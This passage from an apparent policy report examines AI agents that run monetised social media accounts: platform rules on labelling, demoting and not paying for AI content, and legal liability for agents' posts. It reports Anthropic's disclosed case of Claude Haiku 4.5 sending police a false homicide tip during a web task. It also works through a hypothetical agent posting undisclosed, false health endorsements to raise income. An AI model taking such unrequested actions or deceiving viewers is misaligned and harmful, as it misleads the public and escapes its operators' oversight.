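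The 28 accounts that published the posts are a closer comparison, though the sample is tiny. The researchers set up an automated workflow for one AI-generated persona that took prompts from a spreadsheet, used GPT-4o to write the text, generated matching pictures and videos, and published them on every tested platform without further help. The researchers wrote the prompts and held the accounts, so the workflow was closer to a script than to an agent. Two months after the experiment began, Bluesky had removed all four of its publishing accounts and X had removed two of its four, in both cases for inauthentic behaviour. The researchers mention no removals of publishing accounts on the other five platforms, even though they bought fake engagement there too. An account that posted the same videos but bought no engagement would have given the platforms less reason to act.

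## What platforms allow, label, demote and refuse to pay

An agent can usually post on the large platforms without breaking any rule about AI. It has more trouble reaching strangers and earning money, because several platforms now withhold views or payment from AI-made posts that they allow to stay online. Each kind of rule threatens one or more of the conditions for a viable account:

| Kind of rule | What happens | What becomes harder |
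| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | Posts stay up with a notice about AI | Earning more than the account spends, if viewers avoid labelled posts |
| Reduced recommendation | Fewer strangers see the posts | Earning more than the account spends |
| No payment | Posts stay up but earn nothing from the platform | Receiving payment |
| Limits on automated access | Software can't post, or can't post as often | Doing the work |
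| Proof of a person | Someone has to show documents or a face | Holding the account and receiving payment |
| Removal | The account disappears | Lasting long enough to recover costs |

### Forty platforms compared

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of 40 popular platforms. Between April and June 2025, the researchers used a program to collect 2,518 web pages that mentioned AI, from terms of service to company blogs. Two researchers checked the pages independently and kept 431 relevant passages. One researcher drafted categories from nine platforms' passages, then two applied them to the whole collection and settled their disagreements by discussion. They didn't calculate how often their classifications agreed before discussing them, so it is hard to know how much the counts depend on judgement.

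Of the 40 platforms, 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content:

| Approach | Platforms |
| --- | --- |
| Apply existing rules, such as those on impersonation, to AI content | 25 |
| Require, encourage or add labels | 18 |
| Help users recognise or filter AI content | 17 |
| Control what the platform's own AI tools produce | 14 |
| Limit payment for AI content | 6 |
| Restrict AI posts that break no other rule | 5 |

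All of these approaches concern content or tools, and none depends on whether a person or an agent runs the account. The researchers were looking for rules on content, though, so they may have missed rules on agents elsewhere, such as in a platform's terms for developers.

Six platforms, most of them sites for creative work, limited payment for AI-generated content: DeviantArt, Medium, Patreon, Pixiv, Reddit and SoundCloud. Medium, Pixiv and Reddit barred it entirely. DeviantArt let people sell AI-generated content if they labeled it, and SoundCloud allowed payment for AI music only if it came from its own AI partners.

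None of the six was a big video platform, but the researchers finished collecting pages just before YouTube reworded its payment rules in July 2025, and X has since excluded automated posts from its programme. The comparison is a good record of mid-2025, but it understates how many platforms limit payment now.

### Labels

Labeling is the easiest requirement for an agent to meet. When Gao and colleagues collected their data, OnlyFans and Pixabay required labels on all AI-generated content, while Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube mainly required them on realistic images, video or sound. On those six, an account about lighthouses would have to label a lifelike video of a storm hitting a lighthouse, but probably not a cartoon of it.

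TikTok does not require a label on scripts, captions or hashtags written with AI, according to *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026). Whether a post needs a label depends on how the pictures were made, not on who runs the account. An agent that writes captions for real photographs therefore needs no label, even if no person chose any of the posts. A filmmaker who writes every word still needs one if the pictures are realistic and AI-generated.

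Since 1 June 2026, Meta has automatically scanned ads on Facebook and Instagram and labelled anything that generative AI made or edited, Gupta reports, and advertisers can't opt out. Meta would now label the whiteboard drawings that Liapakis's agent used to find newsletter subscribers.

AI labels probably do an account little harm. On TikTok in 2025, they made no clear difference to a video's views. Leaving them off can be riskier, since Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Vimeo and YouTube all had penalties for people who repeatedly failed to disclose AI content.

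### Reduced recommendations

On 31 August 2026, Instagram renamed its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile" and announced that it would limit the reach of accounts that feature AI-generated people without using the label (Clarke, 2026, *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*). Users had complained of finding out that people they thought were real didn't exist. The change does not target other kinds of low-quality AI content (Bell, 2026, *Instagram Will Demote AI-Generated Influencers If They Don't Clearly Label Their Account*).

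An owner can avoid the Instagram penalty by turning on the label. An agent that posts only images of lighthouses may not need it. The label doesn't show that an account runs without a human operator, because a team of people can run an AI-generated character, as The Clueless does with Aitana López.

Snapchat's rule is harder to satisfy. Gupta reports that since 1 August 2026, Snapchat has excluded fully AI-generated videos from recommendations on Spotlight, its short-video feed. Videos that people edit or enhance with Snapchat's own AI tools still qualify. A new account has almost no followers, so an agent that makes its videos entirely with AI has little chance of building an audience there.

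On 30 July 2026 LinkedIn added a button for reporting that a post "seems like AI slop". Gupta counts LinkedIn among the platforms that demote AI content. But a report reflects only a reader's suspicion, so a person who writes stiffly may attract as many reports as an agent that writes well.

Even a moderate loss of reach can make an account unprofitable. The cheaper video account described earlier costs $184 a month and, at 50 cents per 1,000 counted views, breaks even at 368,000. At 500,000 views it makes a profit of $66, which a drop in views of just over 26% would wipe out. An account that depends on a recommendation feed would lose far more if the feed excluded it.

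### Refusing payment

YouTube's payment rules are the most important for an agent-run video account because they determine whether a large audience earns any advertising income. On 15 July 2025, the company renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos. The rule applies to whole channels, so a batch of videos that break it can end payment for the others too. Reviewers may look at a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and the ones that account for most of its viewing time.

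YouTube won't pay for AI-generated content that uses generic templates and lacks the creator's "original, authentic insights or perspective". It also won't pay for picture slideshows with little narration or channels that only read out text from websites or news feeds. But a series of similar videos can earn money if each one discusses what is particular about its subject. For example, an agent's channel about lighthouses could qualify if each video explained how one lighthouse survived its worst storm.

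In July 2026 YouTube renamed the rule again, to "Generic or Repetitive Content". Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) lists three categories that can't earn money:

- **Generic or repetitive content:** videos that look like they come from a template, or feel repetitive after several in a row.
- **Unsatisfying or off-putting content:** videos that rely on shock or emotional manipulation, such as repeated scenes of animals in danger.
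- **AI personas on sensitive topics:** AI characters who pose as human experts on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics.

According to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026), the changes took effect on 16 July. YouTube says it only clarified existing rules, and its reviewers may see it that way, but the earlier list of examples didn't mention AI experts. The owner of a channel with an AI doctor would have had trouble predicting the decision from the published text, though YouTube warned that the list was incomplete.

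Agents are especially likely to break the rule on repetition because they learn from their own statistics. Liapakis's agent kept making crude drawings because they did well. On YouTube, such repetition could raise a channel's views for months and then cost it all its advertising income. An operator can reduce this risk by telling the agent to vary its subjects, though the channel will lose some views.

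YouTube also expects monetised videos to entertain or educate viewers rather than exist "for the sole purpose of getting views". An agent instructed only to maximise views violates the spirit of that rule whatever it posts, but reviewers can't see its instructions, so they have to judge the videos.

YouTube may delay payments for up to 90 days while it investigates a violation, and deduct earnings linked to the violation from money it hasn't yet paid out. Running the $184-a-month account through a 90-day delay would cost $552. If YouTube stops paying a channel, its owner also mustn't use another channel to get around the decision, and can lose all their channels for doing so. An owner with fifty channels therefore can't treat the risk to each one as independent.

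On 4 December 2026, YouTube announced that it was starting to exclude fully AI-generated music tracks from subscription payouts (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). These tracks can still earn advertising money, and musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song keep their subscription royalties (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*). YouTube is also recommending less low-quality AI music and labelling songs in which AI played a significant part.

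Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* suggests a reason for treating subscription and advertising income differently. AI tracks dilute the shared pool from which subscription services pay musicians, whereas a company funded by advertising has less reason to object to a track that people play. YouTube's decision fits this argument well, since it applied to subscription income but not to advertising income.

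Pressure from record companies probably mattered too, since music executives had lobbied YouTube for months to make the change. Diab, who manages YouTube's business with record companies, told the Financial Times that cheap AI music was taking money from human artists, but that the financial impact so far was not significant. The change therefore looks more like a precaution than a response to large losses.

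X has used its payment programme to discourage asking for engagement and copying posts. In July 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that Grok, the AI system on X, had become better at catching people who ask for engagement, for example by promising to follow everyone who replies. According to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026), anyone who did this three times would lose their share of revenue and could be suspended. X would pay the original uploader for a copied post, even if the copier had added an introduction or a watermark.

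An agent could easily learn both tactics by imitating successful accounts. They matter less now, because the programme that replaced revenue sharing in September excludes automated posts. This is the broadest exclusion on any of the large platforms, and it would cover a script that posts a newspaper's headlines as well as an agent. TikTok may also exclude fully AI-generated videos.

Gao and colleagues found that in 2025 Reddit barred payment for AI-generated content across the site and required labels on political advertisements that contained it. Gupta, by contrast, writes that Reddit has no platform-wide AI policy and leaves the matter to the volunteers who moderate each forum. An agent might be allowed to post in a particular forum and still earn nothing from Reddit.

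### Automated access and proof of a person

Platforms generally allow software to post, and TikTok and Meta both offer interfaces for outside programs. Either company could withdraw a program's access or limit how often it posts. An agent might still post through a browser, but that would be slower and easier to interrupt.

None of the rules described here creates a type of account that an agent can hold in its own right, and even Moltbook's agents had human owners. Instagram's term "AI-generated profile" refers to the character in the pictures, not to whoever runs the account. A human operator can follow the rules on an agent's behalf, but the rules don't clearly cover an agent with sole control of an account.

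Platforms ask for proof that a person is behind an account mostly when they pay it, and an agent's owner can supply that proof. YouTube also expects its partners to "be who they say they are". It may stop paying a channel that reuses other people's material if reviewers can't tell what the channel's holder contributed. Appearing on camera or explaining the changes helps to show this. An agent that compiles clips could write that explanation, but its owner might find it awkward to claim the work.

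### Removal

Platforms rarely remove an account just for using AI. YouTube reserves termination for exceptional circumstances and more often withholds payment. But Gupta reports that in 2026 it terminated 16 channels for mass-produced videos, even though they had 35 million subscribers between them.

A few platforms ban AI writing altogether. Gao and colleagues found that Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, prohibited both AI-generated and AI-assisted posts. Yelp prohibited reviews that people had drafted or revised with AI. Neither is an obvious place to earn money from an audience, so these bans do little to stop the agents discussed here.

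### Where "fully AI" begins

Several of these rules depend on a distinction between content that AI made and content that a person made with AI's help. Only nine of the 40 platforms in Gao and colleagues' data defined AI-generated content, and their definitions differed. TikTok's covered any image, video or sound that machine learning had generated or modified, while Pixiv's covered only work in which AI did all or most of the production. Medium required writers to disclose AI text, but not AI help with grammar, outlines or fact-checking.

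YouTube's new music rule has the same difficulty. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, expects it to raise questions about what counts as automatic generation. YouTube identifies fully AI tracks with its own detection technology, digital watermarks and uploaders' declarations. If someone spends a week writing lyrics and then has a generator produce the singing and instruments, a watermark would show that a machine made the sound, but not that a person wrote the words.

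Three other cases test the line for video. In the first, a person writes an original script and AI produces everything on screen. In the second, an agent writes and makes the video, and its owner approves it with one click. In the third, an agent works alone under a clear label, and its followers know this and enjoy the results. The table gives the most likely outcome under each rule:

| Rule | Human script, AI video | Agent's draft, approved in one click | Labelled agent with a willing audience |
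| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube's advertising payments | Paid if the videos are varied and original | Same test, but easier to fail | Same test, but easier to fail |
| Instagram's recommendations | Allowed, with a profile label if it features AI people | Same | Allowed |
| Snapchat's Spotlight | Probably excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| X's payment programme | Probably unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid |

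The human script makes little difference. It helps most on YouTube, where a reviewer may notice that the videos have substance. Snapchat could treat a video with a human script as only partly AI-generated, but its staff would need a way to know who wrote the script.

An owner's single click to approve a video shouldn't count for much. At ten seconds each, approving 30 videos takes five minutes a month. A rule that accepted this as human creation would take almost no effort to satisfy, and the platform couldn't easily check whether the owner had watched the videos. Approval means more when the owner rejects most drafts or sends them back with changes. Pixiv's definition handles this reasonably well, since it treats work that someone posts with little or no editing as AI-generated.

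The case against excluding AI agents is strongest when they are labelled, because they deceive nobody and people want to watch them. YouTube and Instagram allow such agents if their videos are good enough. Medium bars AI writing from its payment programme, even if the writer discloses it. There is a fair argument for Medium's approach if readers subscribe to support human writers, but it is weaker for a free video feed, where viewers have chosen to watch and an advertiser is paying to reach them.

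Donatas Smailys, whose company Billo connects brands with human creators, told Gupta that having a real person on camera matters most. None of the rules in the table requires that. He was talking about advertisements, and he has a commercial interest in brands believing it.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

Critics often object that platforms enforce their rules with unreliable software and give people no real way to challenge it. In March 2026 Meta said it would let AI make more decisions about rule-breaking and handle appeals, and months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. Meta flagged their Facebook and Instagram accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for fraud and deception.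 A week later it rejected her appeal and told her she couldn't request another review.

Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

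Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It adds that all five bans the newspaper raised came from its older tools. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that human reviewers would do better. The cases and the petition can't establish an error rate, since the people who complain are the ones who were wrongly banned.

But a lower error rate could still lead to more wrongful bans if automation led Meta to make more decisions. For every 1,000 mistakes staff would make, the tools would make 870 in the same number of decisions, but 20% more decisions would raise that to 1,044. The 13% figure also doesn't measure how often appeals correct mistakes. Meta could use AI for the first decision and still have a person check appeals from accounts that support a business.

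Few platforms offer appeals specifically for AI content. Gao and colleagues found none for decisions to stop paying for it, and Medium stated that removal from its programme was final. Only Pinterest and Vimeo let people contest a mistaken AI label. This gap is serious because even a fairly accurate detector can flag more human accounts than agents when agents are rare. YouTube lets suspended channels reapply for payment, but a creator may lose months of income first.

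An agent-run account faces the same risks and has fewer ways to recover. Its owner may not notice a ban for days. If the agent has no owner, it can't send a genuine passport or persuade a newspaper that it has lost its livelihood. An account that follows every rule may therefore still not last long enough to earn back its costs.

### The platforms' own AI tools

Critics also call it hypocritical to sell AI tools while punishing people who use them. Of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues studied, 17 offered their own AI tools, and 14 of those had tools for making creative content. Quora posted AI-generated answers to some users' questions.

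Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, says AI can help people make more good videos, which the company wants to pay for. According to TechRepublic, he sees the problem as people who use AI to make large numbers of nearly identical videos. YouTube can consistently support the first use and oppose the second, but this requires it to judge quality, which is more subjective than checking for a watermark.

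SoundCloud is harder to defend on these grounds. If it pays for AI music from its partners but not for equally original music from another generator, the rule protects its business arrangements as well as its listeners. However, SoundCloud may be concerned about copyright, and partners can give it some assurance about that. LinkedIn has been more consistent. Around the time it introduced the report button, it replaced its own tool for enhancing posts with one that corrects grammar without changing the writer's voice.

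### Whether the rules change behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, which tested a banner reminding people not to post AI-generated content. The group that saw it had fewer posts flagged as AI-generated, with no significant change in how many questions received answers, according to an announcement quoted by Gao and colleagues. Some people may have just disguised their AI posts better. The reminder still seems to work on some contributors, but most people on that site are trying to help, and someone who runs fifty accounts for money is less likely to heed a banner.

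TikTok's labelling rule had a modest effect at best. More than half of the posts that Stanusch and colleagues examined from AI-only accounts in 2025 had no label or disclosure. X's campaign against copying hadn't stopped it either. Three months after the company announced a system to favour original creators, Bier said it had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in a single payment cycle. Hutchinson gives no earlier count, so copying may have fallen or risen, or X may have become better at detecting it.

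Refusing to recommend content can limit its audience without reducing the supply. Few people play the AI tracks that Deezer keeps out of its recommendations, yet daily uploads of AI music there grew about ninefold between January 2025 and October 2026. Each track costs very little, and someone who sends it to several services loses almost nothing when one rejects it. Agents that make cheap videos could likewise post to every platform and keep the accounts that still earn money.

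## Who is legally answerable

A platform can close an account or stop its income, but people harmed by the account need the law to get compensation. In most cases the operator is answerable for what an agent posts, even if nobody asked for the post. Victims are more likely to fail because they can't find the operator, or because each of them has lost too little to sue, than because nobody is answerable. The law also has gaps, mainly where it depends on what a person knew or intended.

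### The argument that nobody answers

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases in which a machine acts in ways that its manufacturer couldn't foresee. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents that commit crimes. For a social media account, the argument goes like this:

1. An agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it.
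2. The operator neither chose nor foresaw the harmful post.
3. The model's developer was too remote to predict the post, and the law protects the platform that hosted it.
4. Nobody else was involved.
5. Therefore nobody answers for the post.

In most jurisdictions only a legal person can be liable, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares an AI system to a dog, which the law treats as an object even though it can injure people. Someone bitten by a dog can still sue its owner, who may have to pay.

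In a hypothetical case that tests the other premises, an agent runs a video account about sleep. Its owner holds the passwords, receives the money and has told it to increase the account's income. The agent joins a supplement company's affiliate scheme and posts videos in which an AI-generated nurse says that magnesium capsules cured her insomnia and can replace prescription sedatives. The videos don't mention the 20% commission. Two thousand viewers spend $40 each, so the account earns $16,000 and the company keeps $64,000. One viewer abruptly stops taking a prescribed sedative and has a seizure.

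Doublespeed's accounts also promoted a supplement without disclosing the advertising, though people ran that business.

### What the operator answers for

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. An employer, for example, usually answers for what employees do in the course of their work. Agency law doesn't strictly apply to software, because software isn't a person, but some legal scholars would extend the law by analogy.

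Courts can reach much the same result by treating the software as the operator's tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google couldn't avoid liability by arguing that users can check the answers themselves. Neither case involved an agent that sought new business on its own, but the owner of the sleep account did ask for more income.

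The agent's agreement with the supplement company would probably bind the owner as well. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. The same rule would normally cover an agent that accepts a platform's new terms for its owner. It is less clear whether the owner has received proper notice of those terms, which FKKS's *Agentic AI Part II* describes as an unsettled question for consumers who use agents.

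To win a negligence claim, the viewer who had the seizure would have to show that the owner failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable injury. The second premise of the argument is weak because the owner only had to be able to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact post. False health claims are an obvious risk when an agent earns money from a health account and nobody checks its videos. The argument is stronger if the owner banned medical claims, screened every script and reviewed the account each week, but the agent still got around the checks. That owner may not have been negligent, and the viewer might get no compensation. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk.

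The owner of an agent-run account may not direct individual posts, but still chooses the subject, sets the goal and keeps the profits. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that liability for a fully autonomous system depends on what its manufacturer could foresee. For an account with an owner, this gives too little weight to the owner's role.

California has made the second premise harder to use as a defence. Since 1 January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The owner could still argue that the injury was unforeseeable or had another cause. Srinivasan (2026) objects that the law assumes a simple chain from developer to user. The sleep account mostly fits that chain, but would fit less well if the agent had picked up the false claim from other agents on a forum like Moltbook.

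Consumer law is the most direct way to hold the owner answerable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising without proving that anyone meant to deceive. Under its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, a person who promotes a product must clearly disclose any payment that the audience wouldn't expect. The Guides also cover endorsers who only appear to be people, such as the AI nurse.

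### The company that sells the capsules

The fourth premise leaves out the supplement company, which received four-fifths of the money. Under the Endorsement Guides, an advertiser may be liable for false claims by the people who promote its products, even when those people aren't liable themselves. The advertiser should also tell them what they may say and monitor whether they comply. The company never approved the nurse's script, but that alone wouldn't clear it of liability.

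The seller is much easier to find than the agent's owner. Its name is on the product, and its affiliate records show where the commission went. If the agent promotes its owner's products, the owner is the seller, so there is no second defendant.

### The platform and the developer

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. TikTok could therefore probably defeat a claim over hosting the videos, but it is less certain to defeat a claim over recommending them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the platform's recommendations to a child were its own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. Another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about Facebook's recommendations in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025).

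The owner of the sleep account would have trouble using Section 230 as a defense, because it doesn't protect anyone who helped to create the content. Courts haven't settled whether it protects the developer of a model that writes the content.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects a platform that doesn't know it is hosting illegal content. The platform has no general duty to search for illegal videos posted by AI agents, but once a viewer or anyone else sends a clear enough notice about a video, it must act promptly or risk losing that protection. It must also give users a way to declare that a post is advertising.

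Product liability is the usual basis for suing a developer, because a claim can succeed without proof of carelessness. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The ruling didn't decide who was at fault. The developer of a general-purpose model is further removed from the sleep account, because the owner's instructions and tools come between the two.

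Bad information is also hard to treat as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US appeals court rejected a claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The EU's highest court ruled similarly in *Krone* (2021), where a newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps people harmed by software. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it counts software and AI as products, as the anonymous article *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes. The viewer could argue that a model that invents medical advice is defective. The developer would reply that the Directive doesn't treat information as a product, and courts will have to decide where software ends and information begins. The other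 buyers couldn't use the Directive to recover their $40, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss.

The third premise is therefore the strongest part of the argument. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees the most important gaps in the liability of model developers. But the argument works only if every possible defendant escapes liability, and the owner and the supplement company usually won't.

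### Laws that depend on what a person knew

The main rules that could apply to the videos differ in how much they depend on somebody's state of mind:

| Law | What it does | Knowledge or intent needed | State of the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC Act and Endorsement Guides | Ban deceptive advertising and hidden payment | None for a basic violation | In force |
| FTC rule on reviews and testimonials | Bans testimonials from invented people and trade in fake followers | Actual or implied knowledge for civil penalties | In force since October 2024 |
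| California's bot-disclosure law | Bans using an undisclosed bot to deceive people into a purchase or vote | Intent to mislead | In force since July 2019 |
| New York's law on synthetic performers | Requires advertisements to disclose AI-generated performers | Actual knowledge | In force since June 2026 |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Requires disclosure of deepfakes and some AI-written text | None | Applies since August 2026, with extra time for some marking duties |
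| EU Digital Services Act | Requires platforms to deal with notices of illegal content | The platform's knowledge | Fully in force since February 2024 |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products | None | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |

California defines a bot as an online account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, not the result of a person, which comes close to describing an agent-run account. But the law applies to a person who uses the bot intending to mislead others about its artificial identity, and an owner who hasn't looked at the account for months may have no such intention. New York's law has a similar weakness, because an owner may know that the agent makes AI characters without knowing that one of them has started to advertise capsules.

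These laws give owners a reason not to read their agents' scripts. An owner who reads them learns about the nurse and becomes liable under New York's law if the videos stay up, while an owner who never reads them may have a defence. Courts can weaken this incentive by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but simple neglect is harder to punish. New York's fines are $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. If every video were a separate violation, the fines for four videos would equal what the account earned in commission.

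The FTC's rule on testimonials allows civil penalties of over $50,000 per violation if the business knew it was breaking the rule, or if the circumstances imply that it knew. An owner who receives a monthly commission from a supplement company would find it hard to claim complete ignorance.

Responsibility under Article 50 of the AI Act depends more on who is in charge of the AI system than on what they know. The article requires a disclosure that AI wrote a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Written health advice posted without human review would therefore need this disclosure. The duty to disclose deepfakes covers realistic AI images, sound and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events, so it is debatable whether it covers images or video of an invented nurse.

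AIhub writes that the EU's Digital Omnibus proposal, a package of changes to the AI Act, has pushed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028. The delay applies mainly to the rules on high-risk systems. For Article 50, the European Commission proposed extra time only for makers of AI generators already on the market, who must add machine-readable marks to their output. The proposal gives account owners no extra time to comply with the article's rules on deepfakes.

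The EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove that someone's fault had caused the harm. Without it, victims mostly depend on national negligence law.

### Four kinds of operator

To separate a gap in the law from a failure of enforcement, suppose that the claimant knows the operator's name, address and bank balance. If the claim would then succeed, the law itself is adequate. The supplement case comes out differently for different operators:

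| Operator | Who would be liable | What stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive: sees the videos and leaves them up | The operator and probably the supplement company | The cost of suing |
| Absent: hasn't checked for four months | The same, but with a defence under some laws | Proof of knowledge, and of carelessness if someone is injured |
| Untraceable: used another person's documents | The same as for an attentive or absent operator | Finding the operator |
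| Dead: the agent keeps posting | The estate for some claims, and probably the supplement company | Time limits, lack of money, and posts that nobody supervises |

Even buyers with a good claim against the attentive operator may not sue, because hiring a lawyer to recover $40 costs too much to be worthwhile. Together, though, the 2,000 buyers lost $80,000. A regulator could take up the case, or the buyers could sue as a group, if somebody notices the pattern.

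The operator of an account may be easier to identify than its public profile suggests. In the United States, a claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the platform to reveal who receives the money. The recipient may only be someone who rented out their identity. If the money went to a crypto wallet, the claimant may not find even that person, because such payments are often hard to trace.

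Someone can often still be held liable after the operator dies. In England, the Law Reform (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1934 allows many claims against an estate even if the damage occurs after the person's death. If the operator carelessly set up the agent and then died, the viewer could sue the estate for the later seizure. An heir who learns about the account and keeps collecting the income becomes the new operator.

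A responsibility gap exists if the estate has closed, no heir knows about the agent, and the agent pays its bills from its own wallet. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that searching for a responsible owner may then be futile. The sleep account still has the supplement company as a partner, but an account funded by tips or crypto tokens might have no such partner.

### What the Devumi settlement shows

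In 2019 the FTC acted against Devumi, a company that deceived people through automated accounts. It sold fake followers, likes and views on Twitter, YouTube and other platforms. *Social Media Bot Company Devumi LLC Reaches $2.5 Million Settlement with FTC*, by Frey, Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the case as the agency's first complaint about the sale of fake signs of social media influence. The FTC named both the company and its chief executive, German Calas.

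Manatt's *Keeping It Real* reports that the FTC alleged Devumi had filled over 58,000 orders for Twitter followers and over 32,000 for YouTube views. The FTC argued that Devumi had given customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others. That theory could also apply to a company that supplies networks of AI characters, even if its clients choose the products. It applies less well to the provider of a general-purpose model, which has many honest uses.

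The Devumi case shows what the FTC will pursue, but it ended in a settlement, which doesn't bind courts, and no judge tested the theory at trial. MediaPost's *FTC Sanctions CEO Of Company That Sold Fake Followers* reports that Calas was to pay only $250,000 of the $2.5 million penalty, with the rest suspended. That is about $2.64 for each of the roughly 95,000 orders that Manatt lists. The FTC's 2024 rule has since banned selling or buying fake followers for commercial purposes if the seller or buyer knew, or should have known, that they were fake.

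### An agent's false tip to the police

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a real case of a model doing something it wasn't asked to do. Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

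On 18 July 2026, the model opened a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a tip through its form. The model wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

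Anthropic, the operator, didn't choose the tip, but it chose to run the model on random live websites with forms available, so some false submission was foreseeable, even if a murder tip wasn't. If detectives had questioned an innocent person because of the tip, that person would have had an identifiable company to sue, though the suit might have failed.

Criminal law is a poorer fit. In Pennsylvania, a person commits an offence by knowingly giving the police false information. As far as is known, nobody at Anthropic was aware of the tip when the model sent it, and the model isn't a legal person. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports the law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. He has a good point about crimes that require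 intent, such as those under the main US hacking law, but a victim might still have a civil claim.

Anthropic explained that Claude seemed to have been producing example content. An agent might likewise treat the nurse's testimonial as sample copy, but that wouldn't help its owner much, because the FTC judges an advertisement by whether it is likely to mislead its audience.

The police learned of the tip only after Anthropic found it in its own logs, and the model had left the name and contact fields blank. An absent owner might never read an agent's logs, and one who did would have little reason to report what was in them. After the disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, but that instruction doesn't cover a person who runs an agent on a home computer.

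### Who owns the posts and the money

An operator can be liable for a post even if nobody owns the copyright in it. US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture whose listed author was an AI system. The US Copyright Office says prompts alone don't normally give a person enough control to be the author. If the agent writes and illustrates a video by itself, competitors can probably copy the AI-made parts without infringing the account owner's copyright. A person who edits the video, or creatively selects and arranges the clips, can own the copyright in that contribution.

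Operators have a stronger claim to copyright under British law. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. For an agent-run account, that would probably be the operator, though the government has consulted on abolishing this protection for computer-generated works.

The right to the income comes from contracts, not copyright. A platform owes its payments to the account holder, and a supplement company owes commission to whoever joined its scheme. If the account holder has rented their identity to someone else, the two may disagree about who should keep the money, but the platform will normally deal with the person in its records.

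An agent can control a crypto wallet, but it can't own the contents because it isn't a legal person. The money probably belongs to the operator who set up the wallet or, if they have died, to their estate. Giving up the private key wouldn't necessarily change this, so a court might order an operator to hand over money that they own but can no longer access.

### Proposed remedies

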